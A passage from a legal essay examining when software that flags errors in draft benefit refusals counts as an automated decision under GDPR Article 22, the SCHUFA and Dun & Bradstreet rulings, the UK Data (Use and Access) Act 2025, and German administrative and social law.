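Error flags also pose less risk to begin with than many of the tools that worry Green. If officials ignored every flag on a draft refusal, their decisions would be the same as without the tool, unless they had started drafting less carefully. The greater danger may be that the tool legitimizes the drafts. An agency could give officials less time for each claim and then reassure critics that software had checked every refusal. The Board of Veterans' Appeals used its published accuracy rate to reassure Congress in a similar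 way.

Green's demand for evidence before adoption is therefore worth meeting even for an exempt tool. The agency could run the tool on closed cases and publish how many errors officials missed with and without it. If the tool didn't reduce that number, officials' freedom to dismiss its flags would be a poor reason to buy it.

### When a flag counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the AI Act classes the tool as high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions that EU or national law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply when the decision relies on health data, as decisions on sickness benefit claims usually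 do.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs it. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

The Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's ability to pay their debts. A woman who was refused a loan asked how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

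The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the customer would have to ask the bank for an explanation and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

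The flag about the specialist's report almost certainly fails this test. It doesn't determine the outcome, because an official who reads the report may still grant or refuse the benefit. Even if officials opened the report every time the tool mentioned it, they would be relying on the report rather than on the flag.

A flag that points to one particular result comes closer to deciding the case. Suppose the tool marks the draft refusal as incomplete because the worker must also repay €1,800 in earlier benefits, and officials almost always add the repayment in cases like this without checking the calculation. In practice the program has decided that she owes the money. If the officials check the payment records first, they may accept just as many flags, but they make the decision themselves. A court would therefore need to know what officials did after seeing a flag, as well as how often they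 accepted it.

It is uncertain how far *SCHUFA* applies to such a tool, because the ruling concerned a private company that sent a score to another organization for use in a contract. An agency that runs its own tool holds both the official's reasons and the information about the software, so the gap in protection that worried the Court would be smaller. But the worker would have little protection if the agency could avoid Article 22 by having an official click "accept". The older requirement of meaningful involvement may therefore lead to the same result without *SCHUFA*.

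If Article 22 does apply, the worker can have an official review the decision, give her own point of view, contest the decision, and ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice held in 2025 that this information means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. An agency that couldn't explain why its tool had calculated a debt of €1,800 would have trouble complying.

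The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision more directly, as one taken without meaningful human involvement. The decision by the official who added the repayment without checking it would probably count as solely automated under this definition too.

### Full automation in German law

The GDPR leaves room for national law, and Germany has used it to let authorities issue some decisions without an official's involvement. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue an administrative act, such as a permit or a refusal, entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

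Discretion here means an authority's legal freedom to choose the outcome. A margin of assessment is the freedom some laws give an authority to apply a vague term with only limited court review. Standard examples are grading an examination and judging whether a candidate is suitable for the civil service. Section 35a therefore lets a program calculate a fixed fee on its own if a law allows it, but not choose a penalty or grade an examination.

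The warehouse worker's claim would normally fall outside section 35a, because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to proceedings under Germany's Social Code. That code has its own rule, section 31a of Book X, which allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It doesn't expressly ban automating discretionary decisions, although a need for discretion would be an obvious reason to involve an official. The agency must also take account of relevant facts that the claimant provides and the automatic procedure would miss. If the worker wrote that her back had got worse since the examination, the agency would have to consider this even if the form had no field for it.

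Both sections concern decisions issued entirely by a machine, so they barely cover partial assistance. If an official drafts a refusal, considers a flag and signs the result, the decision isn't fully automated. The same seems true if the official accepts every flag without reading it, at least on the wording of section 35a, which sets no minimum amount of human thought. Under other rules, an official who has discretion must exercise it, and a German court can set aside a decision if the official failed to do so.

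Binding correction is harder to classify. Suppose an official at a licensing authority proposes a warning, and a program automatically replaces it with a three-month suspension and sends the letter. The authority could argue that the decision wasn't fully automated because an official worked on the case. But no official chose the suspension, and the law had left that choice to the authority. If the discarded draft counted as enough human involvement, the authority could avoid section 35a's ban on fully automating discretionary decisions by having an official write a draft first.
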